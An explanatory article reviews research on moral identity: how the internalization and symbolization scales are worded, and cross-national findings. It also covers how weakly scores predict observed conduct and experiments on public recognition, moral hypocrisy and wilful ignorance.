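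The five symbolization statements are about whether a person's clothes, reading, hobbies, memberships and activities show their morality to others. None is about how important it is to the person to show it, although researchers often describe symbolization that way. A nurse who wears a uniform and belongs to a professional body might agree with several of the statements without caring what anyone thinks of her.

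This wording causes a serious problem when researchers use symbolization to predict conduct. Someone who spends every Saturday at a food bank can truthfully agree that she takes an active part in things that show she is caring. If the researcher then asks how often she volunteers, the two answers will match because both describe the same Saturdays. If Martin's charity closed and his answers about organisations and activities fell from 5 to 2, his symbolization score would drop from 3.8 to 2.6, although he cared as much as before.

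The Polish data fit this worry. The researchers asked people in two of their samples how often in the past year they had given money, time or blood, or done other good deeds. Symbolization, the public side of moral identity, correlated .38 and .37 with these reports, while internalization, the private side, correlated only .18 and .23. Some of that gap must arise because the symbolization statements on organisations and activities also ask about deeds. A fairer comparison would leave out those statements, or use conduct that doesn't involve joining anything, such as returning a refund. Aquino and Reed's own studies of volunteering and food donation raise the same issue.

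Those two statements also stood out when the Polish researchers tested the structure of the scale. They measured how well the two-subscale model fitted people's answers on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and anything above .90 counts as good. The index was .86 in their most representative sample, of 862 people. It rose to .94 once they allowed for people answering the statements on organisations and activities more alike than the model predicted, and to .96 after a similar allowance for the two reversed statements. The Polish team attributed the first pattern to both statements being about communicating moral traits to others, but, more mundanely, both also depend on joining in.

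### The same nine traits in 67 countries

Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Cillian McHugh compared moral identity across 67 countries in *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?* (2026), using answers from 46,490 adults who rated statements about moral identity on an 11-point scale. Petrova (2026) reports in *Women globally place higher importance on moral identity than men* that women scored higher than men on internalization in 41 countries and lower in two. On symbolization, women scored higher in 21 countries and lower in one.

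Older people had slightly lower scores in the pooled data but slightly higher scores within individual countries. This can happen if the countries with older respondents have lower scores overall, and it is a good reason to distrust any worldwide correlation that ignores nationality.

Scores on both subscales, internalization and symbolization, were higher in countries that put the community before the individual. Acceptance of unequal power was associated with higher symbolization but lower internalization. In cultures that prize competition and visible success, younger people scored higher on symbolization, but older people did not. Petrova suggests that a visible moral reputation may help people who are still establishing their social standing. The cultural differences were generally modest.

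Such differences are hard to interpret because everyone responded to a list of traits that came from one American campus. Petrova points out that duty, loyalty or religious devotion may be more central to being a good person in some non-Western cultures. "Loyal" and "religious" were among the 19 traits on Aquino and Reed's longer list, but were left off the shorter one because too few of the Delaware students had mentioned them. A devout respondent elsewhere might care intensely about being good but give lukewarm answers about being friendly and hardworking.

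Jia and Krettenauer (2017) argue in *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* that the concept of moral identity, not just the list of traits, has a Western bias. It stresses an individual's own morality, whereas people in Eastern cultures see a highly moral person as someone oriented towards society. If they are right, adding a few traits won't remove the bias. Aquino and Reed would reply that the list only has to call up each person's own moral ideal. That is plausible for a Delaware student who thinks first of forgiveness, but nobody can assume that the list does this equally well in 67 countries.

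### Other ways of asking

Other measures start from different questions. The last column gives the most likely source of error in each.

| Measure | What respondents do | What could distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| SIMI, internalization | Rate how much they value having nine moral traits | Nearly everyone values them |
| SIMI, symbolization | Rate how far their activities and belongings show those traits | Past good deeds raise the score |
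| Good Self Assessment | Rate moral traits one at a time for how important it is to be that sort of person | Nearly everyone values them |
| Moral Identity Questionnaire | Rate the importance of moral principles and of acting on them | Answers may overlap with reports of conduct |
| Moral Ideal Self Scale | Describe the person they would ideally like to be | An ideal costs nothing to hold |
| Moral Self-Image Scale | Compare themselves with their own ideal on nine traits | Higher ideals lower the score |
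| Implicit Association Test | Sort words about themselves and moral traits at speed | Liking oneself may speed up the answers |

The psychologist John Gibbs and his colleagues developed the Good Self Assessment. People rate each trait separately, so a researcher can see whether honesty matters more to someone than generosity does. The SIMI scale doesn't allow this comparison.

The Moral Identity Questionnaire, which Black and Reynolds published in 2016, has eight statements about the importance of moral principles and twelve about *moral integrity*, the importance of acting on them. The SIMI scale has no statements about living up to one's principles. *The Moral Identity Questionnaire Predicts Prosocial Behavior Better Than the Moral Identity Scale* (Tissot, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2023) reports two surveys in which the questionnaire's subscales correlated more strongly with good and bad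 behaviour than the SIMI scale did. However, people who say that they always act on their principles will probably also say that they behave well, so the stronger correlations may partly come from the same overlap that affects symbolization.

*Moral Identity as Moral Ideal Self* (Hardy, Walker and colleagues, 2014) used parents' reports of adolescents' behaviour, while the adolescents themselves completed the 20-item Moral Ideal Self Scale. Among 510 young people aged 10 to 18, those with a more moral ideal self were more altruistic and less aggressive, even after the researchers controlled for internalization. The ideal self did not predict cheating, which parents also reported. Parents may be poorly placed to judge cheating, since children can hide it from them.

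The Moral Self-Image Scale uses the same nine traits as the SIMI scale, but its scores are almost unrelated to internalization. Jordan and colleagues found correlations of .03, −.07 and .05 in three American samples. When they asked a different group to compare themselves with the person others wanted them to be, instead of the person they themselves wanted to be, the correlation was .41. The correlations with the original scale may be near zero because people who care a lot about being moral also set themselves higher ideals, which are harder to meet.

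Feedback changed moral self-image only slightly. Jordan and colleagues told some students that they had reached their moral ideal and others that they were some way off. Moral self-image rose by 0.11 on the nine-point scale in the first group and fell by 0.18 in the second. The published results also show a shift in internalization, which would be surprising for a supposedly stable trait. But the averages for the two subscales appear to have been swapped, so the shift may have been in symbolization.

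Jordan and colleagues also measured how readily people excuse wrongdoing, for example by reasoning that nobody is to blame for something all their friends do. People high in internalization were much less likely to accept such excuses, with correlations of about −.45. People with a high moral self-image were slightly more likely to accept them, at about .15. For example, if Martin decides that the supplier should have checked its own payments, he can keep the £600 and still think he is as honest as he wants to be.

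## Whether moral identity scores predict conduct

People with higher moral identity scores behave somewhat better on average, but the relation is weak, and it is weaker when researchers observe behavior than when they ask people about it. Aquino and Reed collected both kinds of evidence in the paper that introduced the SIMI scale. They asked one group of adults whether they had volunteered, and had a teacher secretly record which pupils gave to a food drive.

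### Volunteers and a food drive

Aquino and Reed asked 330 Delaware alumni, with an average age of 42, whether in the past two years they had done anything like helping at a homeless shelter, mentoring troubled young people or visiting patients in a nursing home. Sixty-one per cent said yes. Both subscales, internalization (the private side of moral identity) and symbolization (the public side), predicted the answer, even after adjustment for age, gender and impression management. Each extra point of internalization roughly doubled the odds of having volunteered, and each extra point of symbolization raised them by 75 per cent.

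Internalization looks like the stronger predictor here only because its scores were so crowded near the top that one point covered more than two standard deviations, compared with about one and a half for symbolization. If an average graduate had a 61 per cent chance of having volunteered, the chance was about 68 per cent for someone one standard deviation higher on internalization and about 70 per cent for someone one standard deviation higher on symbolization.

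Aquino and Reed also expected volunteers with a strong moral identity to find the work more satisfying and to feel more involved in it. Symbolization predicted both, but internalization predicted neither. People high in internalization mainly felt they had chosen freely to volunteer. If symbolization measures only a wish to look good, it isn't obvious why people who score high on it would find volunteering more satisfying.

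All of these data came from a single questionnaire. Impression management was unrelated to reported volunteering, which is mildly reassuring. But some people may remember their past too favorably without trying to impress anyone, and the symbolization statements about memberships and activities partly measure volunteering.

The food drive is better evidence because Aquino and Reed didn't have to rely on self-reports. Three months after completing the scale, the Florida high school students who had written self-descriptions heard from their teacher about a two-day collection for a local charity. The teacher said that giving was voluntary and wouldn't affect their grades, but secretly noted who gave and later counted each student's cans. Of the 145 students with complete data, 54 per cent gave something, and the average was 0.8 cans.

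Only internalization predicted giving, and the evidence for that is weaker than Aquino and Reed's table suggests. The table marks internalization's effect on whether students gave at all as statistically significant, but the coefficient was .59 with a standard error of .32, which gives a p-value of about .07, above the usual limit of .05. The same table marks another result as only marginal, although its p-value is about .01, so the two marks may have been swapped. The best estimate is that each extra point of internalization raised the odds of giving by 80 per cent, but the data are consistent with anything from a 4 per cent fall to more than a tripling.

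The result for the number of cans was statistically stronger, with a p-value of about .01. It overlaps with the result for whether students gave at all, because every student who gave nothing also counts as having given zero cans. The number of cans is also better evidence that the two subscales differ. It correlated .28 with internalization and .06 with symbolization, and if the true correlations were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. For giving at all, the correlations were .25 and .14, and chance could easily explain the difference.

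The students didn't know that anyone was keeping a record, but their giving wasn't secret. The teacher had told them that the collection box would be near the front of the class, and anyone nearby could have seen them arrive with a bag of cans. The study therefore tests whether internalization predicts real giving, but not what students would have done if nobody could have known.

### Pooling 111 studies

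Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, with a margin of error from .19 to .25. Moral identity therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance in behaviour. If we picked two people at random, the one with the higher moral identity score would behave better about 57 times in 100.

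The table shows how the correlation varied with the method. The first three rows group the studies by how researchers measured both identity and conduct, and the last four group the same studies by how researchers measured conduct alone.

| Method | Number of results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated identity, self-reported conduct | 67 | .25 |
| Self-rated identity, conduct observed or reported by someone else | 47 | .21 |
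| Reaction-time tests of identity, or experiments that brought it to mind | 10 | .11 |
| Past conduct, reported by the person | 51 | .25 |
| Conduct reported by someone else | 21 | .25 |
| Intentions, reported by the person | 18 | .19 |
| Conduct that researchers observed | 34 | .17 |

More than half of the results came from people who rated both their moral identity and their own behaviour. A wish to look good could inflate both ratings, and these studies produced the highest correlation of the three study types. In studies where researchers observed behaviour, the average correlation was lower, at .17, or about 3 per cent of the variance.

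The figure of .11 is hard to interpret because six of the ten studies behind it were experiments in which researchers tried to make people think of themselves as moral and then looked for a change. A weak result in those experiments may only mean that the reminder was weak. Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that reaction-time tests have no clear advantage over questionnaires, though reaction-time tests are harder to fake.

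Results varied widely between studies, and Hertz and Krettenauer estimated that 82 per cent of this variation came from something other than chance differences in who took part. A rough calculation, which assumes that every study had the average sample of about 310 people, puts most of the true correlations between about zero and .43. Moral identity would then predict conduct fairly well in some settings and hardly at all in others.

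Hertz and Krettenauer could explain only a little of this. They had expected moral identity to predict helping better than it predicts avoiding harm, because helping is more a matter of choice, but the correlation was .22 for both. They had also expected a stronger relation among adults than among teenagers, whose identities are still forming, but age made no difference. Studies from collectivist countries averaged .14, compared with .23 elsewhere, but there were only ten and the gap could be due to chance. *Virtue on the Inside, Help on the Outside* (2026) uses moral identity theory to study helpfulness in teenagers, on the grounds that psychologists still know little about why some are more helpful than others.

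Selective publication probably didn't create the overall result. A fifth of the correlations came from unpublished work, and their average was about the same as that of the published ones. Smaller studies tended only slightly to report stronger effects. However, Hertz and Krettenauer's search ended in July 2015, before many psychologists had begun to preregister their studies (publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data).

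### One act or a habit

The gap between the correlations for self-reported conduct (.25) and observed conduct (.17) may reflect how much behaviour each measure covers, as well as any tendency for people to flatter themselves. A questionnaire may ask about two years of behaviour, while an experimenter usually sees a single choice. Someone might hand in a lost wallet on Tuesday and keep a refund he wasn't owed on Thursday, so either act alone is a poor guide to how he usually behaves.

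The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If a trait has the same correlation with each of several acts, then

correlation with the average of k acts = correlation with one act × √[k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)c)]

Suppose that any two acts by the same person correlate at .3, and that researchers watch each person five times instead of once. A correlation of .17 between moral identity and one act would then rise to .17 × √(5 ÷ (1 + 4 × .3)), or about .26, for the five acts combined. That increase would close the gap even if no one had exaggerated. The .3 is only a guess, but Hertz and Krettenauer also suggest that moral identity predicts general habits better than behaviour in one narrow situation.

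The studies in which someone else described the person's conduct support this explanation. Their correlations also averaged .25, and a colleague or parent who hasn't seen the questionnaire can't adjust a report to match it. But informants can be misled. If Martin talks about fairness at every meeting, his manager may rate him as fair without ever seeing his bank statements. The agreement between self-reports and other people's reports makes it unlikely that the correlation comes mostly from people lying on questionnaires, but it doesn't rule out that both reports reflect a reputation Martin and his manager believe.

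### The public side of moral identity

Hertz and Krettenauer's average can't show which subscale predicts conduct better. When a study reported both internalization and symbolization, they used only internalization, because earlier research had generally found it more predictive. They also thought symbolization was probably less valid, since it mentions only a few of the ways people express their morality.

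On the usual account, internalization leads people to do good whether or not anyone notices, while symbolization leads them to do good when others can see it. The food drive roughly fits this account, but two later surveys do not. In the first, of 228 people, symbolization was the only significant predictor of three of the four kinds of helping. The researchers suspected that people did these kinds of helping in view of others, so they asked another 299 people about public and private good deeds separately. Symbolization predicted both, and internalization generally predicted neither.

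If these results are right, symbolization must reflect more than a desire for praise. But people in both surveys reported their own conduct, and those who like to display their morality may be the most willing to tell a researcher about good deeds they did in private. The overlap between the symbolization statements and the questions about helping could also produce much of the pattern.

More surveys of this kind won't settle the matter. For example, *The association between moral identity and prosocial behavior among college students* reports that students who scored higher on either subscale helped more. It attributes the result for internalization to inner standards and the result for symbolization to a desire for approval. That may be true, but the correlations would look the same if both groups of students had helped for the same reason.

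### Tossing a coin in private

Researchers can approximate private conduct by giving people a chance to lie without being caught. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange did this in three online experiments (*Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, 2019), measuring moral identity with only the internalization subscale. The largest experiment, which they preregistered, had 607 American participants. They each had to divide two dull arithmetic tasks between themselves and an anonymous partner. One task took 5 minutes, the other took 20, and both paid the same. Participants could take the short task, take the long one, or toss a coin of their own and report how it landed.

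Fifty-three per cent of participants took the short task without a coin toss, and 40 per cent chose to toss a coin. Of the 242 who said they would toss it, 69 per cent reported that they had won the short task. About half should have lost a fair toss, so roughly four in ten of those must have lied or never tossed the coin.

Each extra point of moral identity, on a seven-point scale, raised the odds of making a fair or generous opening choice by about a third but had no detectable effect on the reported result of the toss. Dong and colleagues concluded that moral identity motivates people to appear moral in public but not to be honest in private.

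The result for private honesty is uncertain. The best estimate is that each extra point of moral identity raised the odds of reporting the long task by 12 per cent, but the data are consistent with anything from a 22 per cent fall to a 64 per cent rise. That range includes the effect on the opening choice, so the experiment doesn't show that moral identity matters less in private. The coin toss also makes any real difference in honesty between people with high and low scores harder to detect, because an honest person who wins the toss gives the same answer as a liar who loses it.

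Another of their experiments, with 326 people, avoided this problem by replacing the coin with a computer that always assigned the long task, so anyone who then started the short one had cheated. Of the 233 people who used the computer and went on to a task, 88 per cent cheated. This time moral identity did predict honesty, with each extra point raising the odds of honesty by 53 per cent. Dong and colleagues suggest that these participants didn't feel fully anonymous and behaved better because they thought someone might find out. That is possible, but the result may also reflect the fact that cheats could no longer be mistaken for honest people who got lucky. The difference between the coin and computer estimates is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't support strong conclusions.

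The effect on visible conduct isn't entirely stable either. In the computer experiment and a smaller one with 218 people, moral identity predicted the opening choice only among participants the researchers had led to feel morally superior to others.

The computer experiment also shows that a correlation reveals little about how honest people are overall. The average participant scored 6.1 out of 7 on moral identity, and about 12 per cent of those who used the computer were honest. Raising the score to the maximum of 7 would increase the chance of honesty to only about 17 per cent. As with the food bank workers in Northtown, people who claimed more behaved better than those who claimed less, but nearly all fell well short of their claims.

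### Other predictors of good conduct

Damon and Hart suggested that the centrality of morality to the self may be the most powerful influence on whether people act on their moral judgments. Hertz and Krettenauer saw no reason to put moral identity ahead of other explanations. Their average correlation of .22 is close to the .18 that an earlier meta-analysis found for the emotions young people expect to feel after doing right or wrong, and to the average effect of .21 in social psychology. Moral judgment explains no more than 10 per cent of the variance in behaviour, but that upper limit is still higher than the roughly 5 per cent that moral identity explains.

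These averages can be compared only roughly, because they come from studies of different people doing different things. A study that compares young offenders with their classmates will find larger differences than one that compares university students with each other. The averages also don't test Damon and Hart's claim, because they don't show whether judgment and conduct match more closely in people with a strong moral identity. But if moral identity were far more powerful than everything else, its average would probably stand out more.

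Measuring several predictors in the same people allows a fairer comparison. Hardy (2006), in *Identity, Reasoning, and Emotion*, did this with 91 university students. Those with a stronger prosocial identity, meaning that they saw helping others as part of who they were, behaved more prosocially. So did those with more empathy, but moral reasoning made no detectable difference. With only 91 people, researchers would miss a true correlation of .2 about half the time, so the result doesn't show that moral reasoning is unimportant.

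Pavlović, Azevedo and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning*, surveyed 51,404 people in 69 countries during the first wave of the pandemic. They asked how far people avoided contact with others, kept up hygiene and supported restrictions. They then trained a model to predict the answers from about two dozen other measures, including self-control, political views, age, belief in conspiracy theories and both sides of moral identity. To find out how much each measure contributed, they scrambled its values and checked how much worse the predictions became. They ran these checks on a fifth of the participants, whose data they had kept out of training.

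Internalization was the most consistent predictor overall and the best predictor of avoiding contact. For hygiene, a sense of social belonging and a view of morality as cooperation contributed more consistently. This is some of the best support for moral identity as a predictor, because the study tested it alongside many alternatives in many countries. But all the measures together explained only 13 per cent of the variance in avoiding contact, 20 per cent in hygiene and 15 per cent in support for restrictions. Pavlović and colleagues didn't preregister the study, and participants reported their own behaviour at a time when most people claimed to be following the rules closely.

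*Honesty-humility*, a personality trait that combines sincerity, fairness and modesty with a lack of greed, is a serious rival to moral identity as a predictor of dishonesty. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) treats it as established that people high in this trait cheat less in experiments, and reanalyses 16 studies to measure the effect more precisely. *Cheating to benefit others* (Thielmann, 2023) reports two further studies in which people could lie for money, one with 775 people in Germany and a preregistered one with 737 in Britain. People high in honesty-humility lied less whether the money went to themselves, to another participant or to a charity.

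Honesty-humility also predicts what students say about their own cheating. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* reports a preregistered correlation of −.31, with a margin of error from −.40 to −.20. This is somewhat stronger than Hertz and Krettenauer's average of .25 between moral identity and self-reported conduct, though their average covers many kinds of behaviour, not just cheating.

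The comparison favours honesty-humility partly because of the content of the questionnaires. One honesty-humility item is about whether the person would steal a million dollars if they could be sure of getting away with it, while the SIMI scale is about whether being honest would feel good. A question about temptation is likely to predict cheating better than a question about ideals, and it is probably the more useful one to ask before giving someone access to company accounts. But an answer about stealing is already close to a prediction of conduct, so it does less to explain why some people resist temptation.

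### Moral identity and moral judgment together

All these correlations rest on the assumption that moral identity makes people behave better by the researcher's standard. Scott Reynolds and Tara Ceranic argued in 2007 that it works together with people's own moral judgments, especially where there is no broad agreement about what is right. If so, a strong moral identity might lead two people to act in opposite ways, each doing what they think is right.

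An invented example shows how this would affect the correlation. Suppose 80 per cent of accountants think it is wrong to keep a supplier's double refund, and within this group moral identity correlates .3 with returning the money. The other 20 per cent sincerely believe that suppliers should bear the cost of their own mistakes, and for them the correlation is −.3. If the groups are otherwise alike, a researcher who combines them will find a correlation of about .18. The researcher may conclude that moral identity hardly matters, although it has a larger effect within each group.

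People disagreed about the rules during the pandemic. *Moral Identity Predicts Adherence to COVID‐19 Mitigation Procedures Depending on Political Ideology* starts from the idea that people high in internalization will follow the rules if they personally think it is right, while people high in symbolization will follow them if they think others widely regard it as right. In the United States and New Zealand, the relation between moral identity and compliance depended on political ideology. A worldwide average like the one Pavlović and colleagues calculated can hide such differences.

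Xu and Ma (2015), in *How can a deontological decision lead to moral behavior*, looked at how people go from making a decision on principle to acting on it. They proposed that moral identity affects how reliably people do this, which is close to Blasi's original idea. A strong moral identity may also influence conduct without much deliberation. According to *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, Xu and Ma observed that people with a high moral identity tend to be honest by intuition, while people with a low one tend towards dishonesty.

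Moral identity may also make excuses less likely to stop people from acting on their moral judgment. Hardy, Bean and Olsen (2014), in *Moral Identity and Adolescent Prosocial and Antisocial Behaviors*, studied 384 adolescents and asked whether moral identity changes how strongly self-control and the habit of excusing wrongdoing are related to behaviour. Hertz and Krettenauer cite the results as evidence that excuses affect behaviour less in people with a strong moral identity. If that is right, Ruth and Martin could both think of the excuse that the supplier should have checked its payments, but only Martin would keep the £600 because of it.

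Findings like these help explain the weak overall correlation, but they are still correlations. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) pooled 110 studies with 44,441 people and found that gender, personality and the working environment, including leadership style and ethical climate, were all strongly associated with moral identity. Each of these could also affect conduct directly. In the food drive, girls scored higher on internalization and had more than twice the odds of giving, so Aquino and Reed had to separate the effect of gender from that of moral identity. They could not do the same for influences they hadn't measured, such as having parents who keep plenty of food at home and talk about charity.

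## Experiments that vary who is watching

If researchers randomly assign people to give in public or in private, the two groups will on average have had similar upbringings, so a difference in giving must come from the audience or from luck. This helps to separate moral motivation from self-presentation, because a wish to impress other people matters only if they can find out. In the economists' image model, Ruth returns the refund whether or not her colleagues are watching, and Martin may return it only when they are.

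*Does observability affect prosociality?* classifies experiments by whether anyone can learn who a person is and what that person did. A picture of staring eyes creates only a feeling of being watched. A researcher who records each gift without the giver's name learns only what the person did, while a charity that publishes its donors' names reveals both conduct and identity. Self-signalling can occur even in complete privacy.

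Researchers first measure participants' moral identity, then randomly assign some of them to be watched and check whether this changes conduct more for people with some scores than others. Such a study can show that an audience changes conduct, and for whom. It can't show that moral identity is the reason these people differ, because researchers can't randomly assign moral identity.

### Promising donors recognition

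Karen Winterich, Vikas Mittal and Karl Aquino used this design in *When does recognition increase charitable behavior?* (2013), which reports three studies of giving money and volunteering. Rice Business' *The Science of Donor Recognition*, a summary from Mittal's university, describes the procedure. Almost 900 working adults aged 18 to 85 answered questions about the private side of moral identity (internalization) and the public side (symbolization). They could then offer a future gift of money or time to a particular charity. The researchers promised recognition to some of them, chosen at random. This recognition could be public, such as a list of donors on the charity's website, or private, such as a thank-you card.

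Winterich, Aquino and colleagues reported two more studies, both about volunteering time, in *When Moral Identity Symbolization Motivates Prosocial Behavior* (2013). In both papers, recognition increased giving among people high in symbolization and low in internalization. The last row of the table comes from Penn State's *Does the promise of recognition really prompt good deeds?*, a summary of the volunteering studies.

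| Internalization | Symbolization | Response to promised recognition |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Little change; they tend to help anyway |
| High | Low | Little change; they tend to help anyway |
| Low | High | More giving and volunteering |
| Low | Low | Little change; they are unlikely to help either way |

In this three-way interaction, the effect of recognition depends on symbolization, and the strength of that dependence varies with internalization. A charity that chose whom to recognize by symbolization alone would spend money on plaques for donors who would have given anyway.

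"Low" internalization here means low relative to other participants. Among the Delaware alumni used to test the SIMI scale, someone one standard deviation below average still scored above 4 out of 5. If the working adults resembled them, those who responded to recognition were mostly people who agreed that being moral mattered to them, but less strongly than others did. It is also unclear whether a plaque would move Martin, because his symbolization is high but his internalization is average.

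The group that responded to recognition, people low in internalization and high in symbolization, was probably small. The two scales correlate at about .4, so a median split on both would put only about 18 per cent of people in that group. In a study of 300 people that is about 55, or 27 or 28 each with and without recognition. Five studies with the same result are more convincing than one, but three researchers worked on both papers, and a larger test by another team would be stronger evidence than a sixth study of this size.

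People high in internalization may not have responded to recognition because they don't care about it, or because they were already offering about as much as they could. A woman who has promised every free Saturday to a hospice can't add another, even if the hospice offers to print her name. Promising a gift is also easier than giving one, and people tend to overestimate how generous they will be.

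Hardly anyone sees a thank-you card except the donor who receives it, which complicates the idea that these donors are performing for a crowd. According to Rice Business, people high in symbolization expect a favourable reaction from others to strengthen their view of themselves as moral. If so, recognition may work partly by reassuring these donors that they are moral, and their self-presentation would be aimed at themselves as well as at others.

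Denis, Pecheux and Warlop (2020), in *When Public Recognition Inhibits Prosocial Behavior*, found that public recognition increased giving among people with a strong need for approval but could reduce it among others. One plausible reason is that people who would otherwise give quietly don't want to look as if they did it for the credit.

### Offering time to a lonely stranger

A preregistered experiment from another team supports part of the pattern. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, had 280 undergraduates read a note supposedly from a lonely stranger but written by the researchers. They told some students that nobody else would read the note and that their responses were private. They told others that a research assistant would read everything and that the stranger knew about the opportunity to help. Each student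 could then offer to spend zero to ten hours with the stranger.

On average, the audience made no reliable difference to the hours students offered. But when others would know, each extra point of symbolization was associated with about 40 per cent more hours. In private, it was associated with about 11 per cent fewer, which is statistically indistinguishable from no association. The difference between these two associations had a p-value of .03, so the evidence is only suggestive. McCauley and colleagues concluded that symbolization reflects a desire to avoid disapproval.

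This result conflicts with the surveys in which symbolization predicted private good deeds as well as public ones. Those surveys relied on self-reports, so the experiment is better evidence on this point.

The results for internalization are imprecise. Each extra point on the internalization scale went with about 45 per cent more hours in private and 15 per cent more in public, but the private estimate is compatible with anything from a 13 per cent fall to more than a doubling. The experiment therefore can't confirm that people high in internalization help regardless of who knows.

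### Tossing a coin for the better task

The psychologist Daniel Batson designed a situation in which people could look fair without being fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports studies in which female undergraduates assigned two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant. One task had positive consequences for whoever did it, and the other was dull. In the first study, the researchers didn't mention morality. Sixteen of the 20 students gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do.

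In the second study, the researchers suggested tossing a coin as a fair way to assign the tasks, but did not require it. Ten of the 20 students tossed the coin, and nine of those ten took the better task. If everyone followed a fair coin, nine or more out of ten would get the better task in only about one in a hundred such experiments, so although some of the nine must have won honestly, probably not all of them did. In a third study, students could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and they were more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the better one.

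Batson also measured how responsible people said they felt for acting morally. Those who scored higher tossed the coin more often, but they weren't more likely to give the other person the better task. Their moral self-description therefore predicted only the part that looks fair. The 1997 experiment is far too small to establish this by itself, because only one person who tossed the coin gave away the better task.

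Some participants win the coin toss honestly, which adds a further difficulty, as it did in the experiment by Dong and colleagues. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for the idea that this could explain why responsibility scores failed to predict fair conduct, or for the idea that people falsified the toss because they had forgotten about social standards.

Batson uses the term *moral hypocrisy* for a wish to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifice that being moral requires. But someone could toss the coin sincerely, hoping to win, and decide to ignore the result only after losing. Batson and Elizabeth Thompson call this *overpowered integrity* in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, where they report evidence of both. The distinction matters for moral identity because a person with overpowered integrity does have a moral motive, which a stronger one overrides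 once the sacrifice becomes clear, whereas a hypocrite in Batson's sense never intended to make it.

Offering a coin that nobody can cheat with should separate sincere people, who would accept it as readily as any other coin, from hypocrites, who would refuse it. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in another paper called *Moral hypocrisy*, ran three studies with 256 people in total. In the third, people were willing to let a coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. This favours hypocrisy as the explanation, and suggests that people were fairly aware of what they were doing, since those who had deceived themselves about their own fairness would have had no reason to avoid a coin they couldn't cheat with. In the first two studies, hypocrisy was also associated with valuing conformity, which fits a desire to look moral to others.

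### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants could click a free button to learn whether their choice would hurt a stranger. They could also leave it unclicked and stay ignorant, which, unlike misreporting a coin flip, required no lie. The chance to stay ignorant roughly halved the share of people who chose the fair option, compared with a version in which everyone knew the consequences from the start. So at least some people in that version chose fairly because they couldn't avoid knowing how the alternative would affect the stranger.

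Dana and colleagues also tried versions in which the recipient couldn't be sure how the chooser's actions had led to the outcome. Generosity fell in those versions too. They protect the chooser's reputation, while the hidden-information version also protects her opinion of herself.

Participants may also care what the researchers think of them. They might choose fairly because the experimenter will see their choice, and stay ignorant because that looks better to the experimenter than greed. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure meant to remove this concern. People still chose to remain ignorant, and fair behaviour still fell. This suggests that self-image plays a part, but Exley and Kessler later attributed at most about a third of such avoidance to it.

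Neither experiment measured moral identity. They show how far fairness drops on average when people have an excuse, but not whether Ruth would click the button more readily than Martin.

### Tolerance for other people's inconsistency

People also judge the gap between words and deeds in others. Suppose a clothing company promises decent wages on its website, and a newspaper reports that its factories don't pay them. Demasi and Voegtlin (2022), in *When the Private and the Public Self Don't Align*, studied reactions to such contradictions. In two of their studies, every participant received inconsistent information about a company's social responsibility. In a third, some participants received consistent information instead, to check that the inconsistency explained the reactions.

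People whose symbolization exceeded their internalization reacted less negatively to the inconsistency, were less angry and were less willing to act to change the company's behaviour. Demasi and Voegtlin suggest that these people see the company as similar to themselves, because it displays moral values more than it lives by them, and so feel no conflict that would make them angry. The pattern was stronger among extraverts and weaker among people high in neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion).

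A simpler explanation is that these people care less about morality. Two customers might both score 3 on symbolization, while one scores 4.8 on internalization and the other 3.6. The second has a smaller gap between private concern and public display and will probably be less angry at the company, but both display their morality equally. Comparing people by this gap therefore can't show whether public display is related to the reaction.

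The description may not literally fit many people, either. Given the averages and spread that Aquino and Reed found among the Delaware alumni, only one or two people in a hundred would score higher on symbolization than on internalization. The result also concerns anger and willingness to act, so it doesn't show that people who tolerate a company's hypocrisy behave more hypocritically themselves.

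### Whether hypocrisy refutes moral identity

In *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011), Batson concluded that there was considerable evidence for moral hypocrisy and very little for moral integrity, the motivation to actually be moral. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues reached a similar view by asking people about their goals. People described more moral goals when they thought of themselves as someone others were watching than as the one making decisions.

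Hertz and Krettenauer, who pooled the studies of moral identity and behaviour, replied by asking why people who say that morality matters to them behave better if people only want to appear moral, not to be moral. They took the hypocrisy research to predict a correlation of zero between moral identity and behaviour, but they found a correlation of .17 even for behaviour that researchers observed.

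Concern for image can produce a correlation between moral identity scores and generosity. Suppose 200 people fill in a moral identity questionnaire, and half score high purely because they care more about how they look. The two halves are equally generous in private, but the high scorers may give more when a charity collector is watching.

| | Donors among 100 high scorers | Donors among 100 low scorers | Correlation between score and giving |
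|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will know who gave | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Colleagues are watching | 60 | 43 | .17 |

A researcher who saw only the second row would find exactly the pooled correlation for observed conduct, even though moral identity scores in this group are unrelated to moral motivation. Observing conduct guards against false reports of good deeds, but people may still do good deeds for show. The food drive has the same weakness, because classmates could see who brought in cans.

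Image concern would have to be very powerful to do all the work, though. If it is the only thing connecting the questionnaire to conduct, then

correlation of score with conduct = correlation of score with image concern × correlation of image concern with conduct

Aquino and Reed found a correlation of .18 between internalization and impression management. For impression management alone to produce the .17 correlation between internalization and observed behaviour, it would have to correlate .17 ÷ .18, or about .94, with good conduct, which is implausibly high for this field. Their measure may have captured only part of people's concern for image. But even if the true correlation between image concern and internalization were .40, image concern would have to correlate about .43 with conduct, roughly twice the usual size of an effect in social psychology. Image concern therefore probably explains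 some, but not all, of the relation between internalization and observed behaviour.

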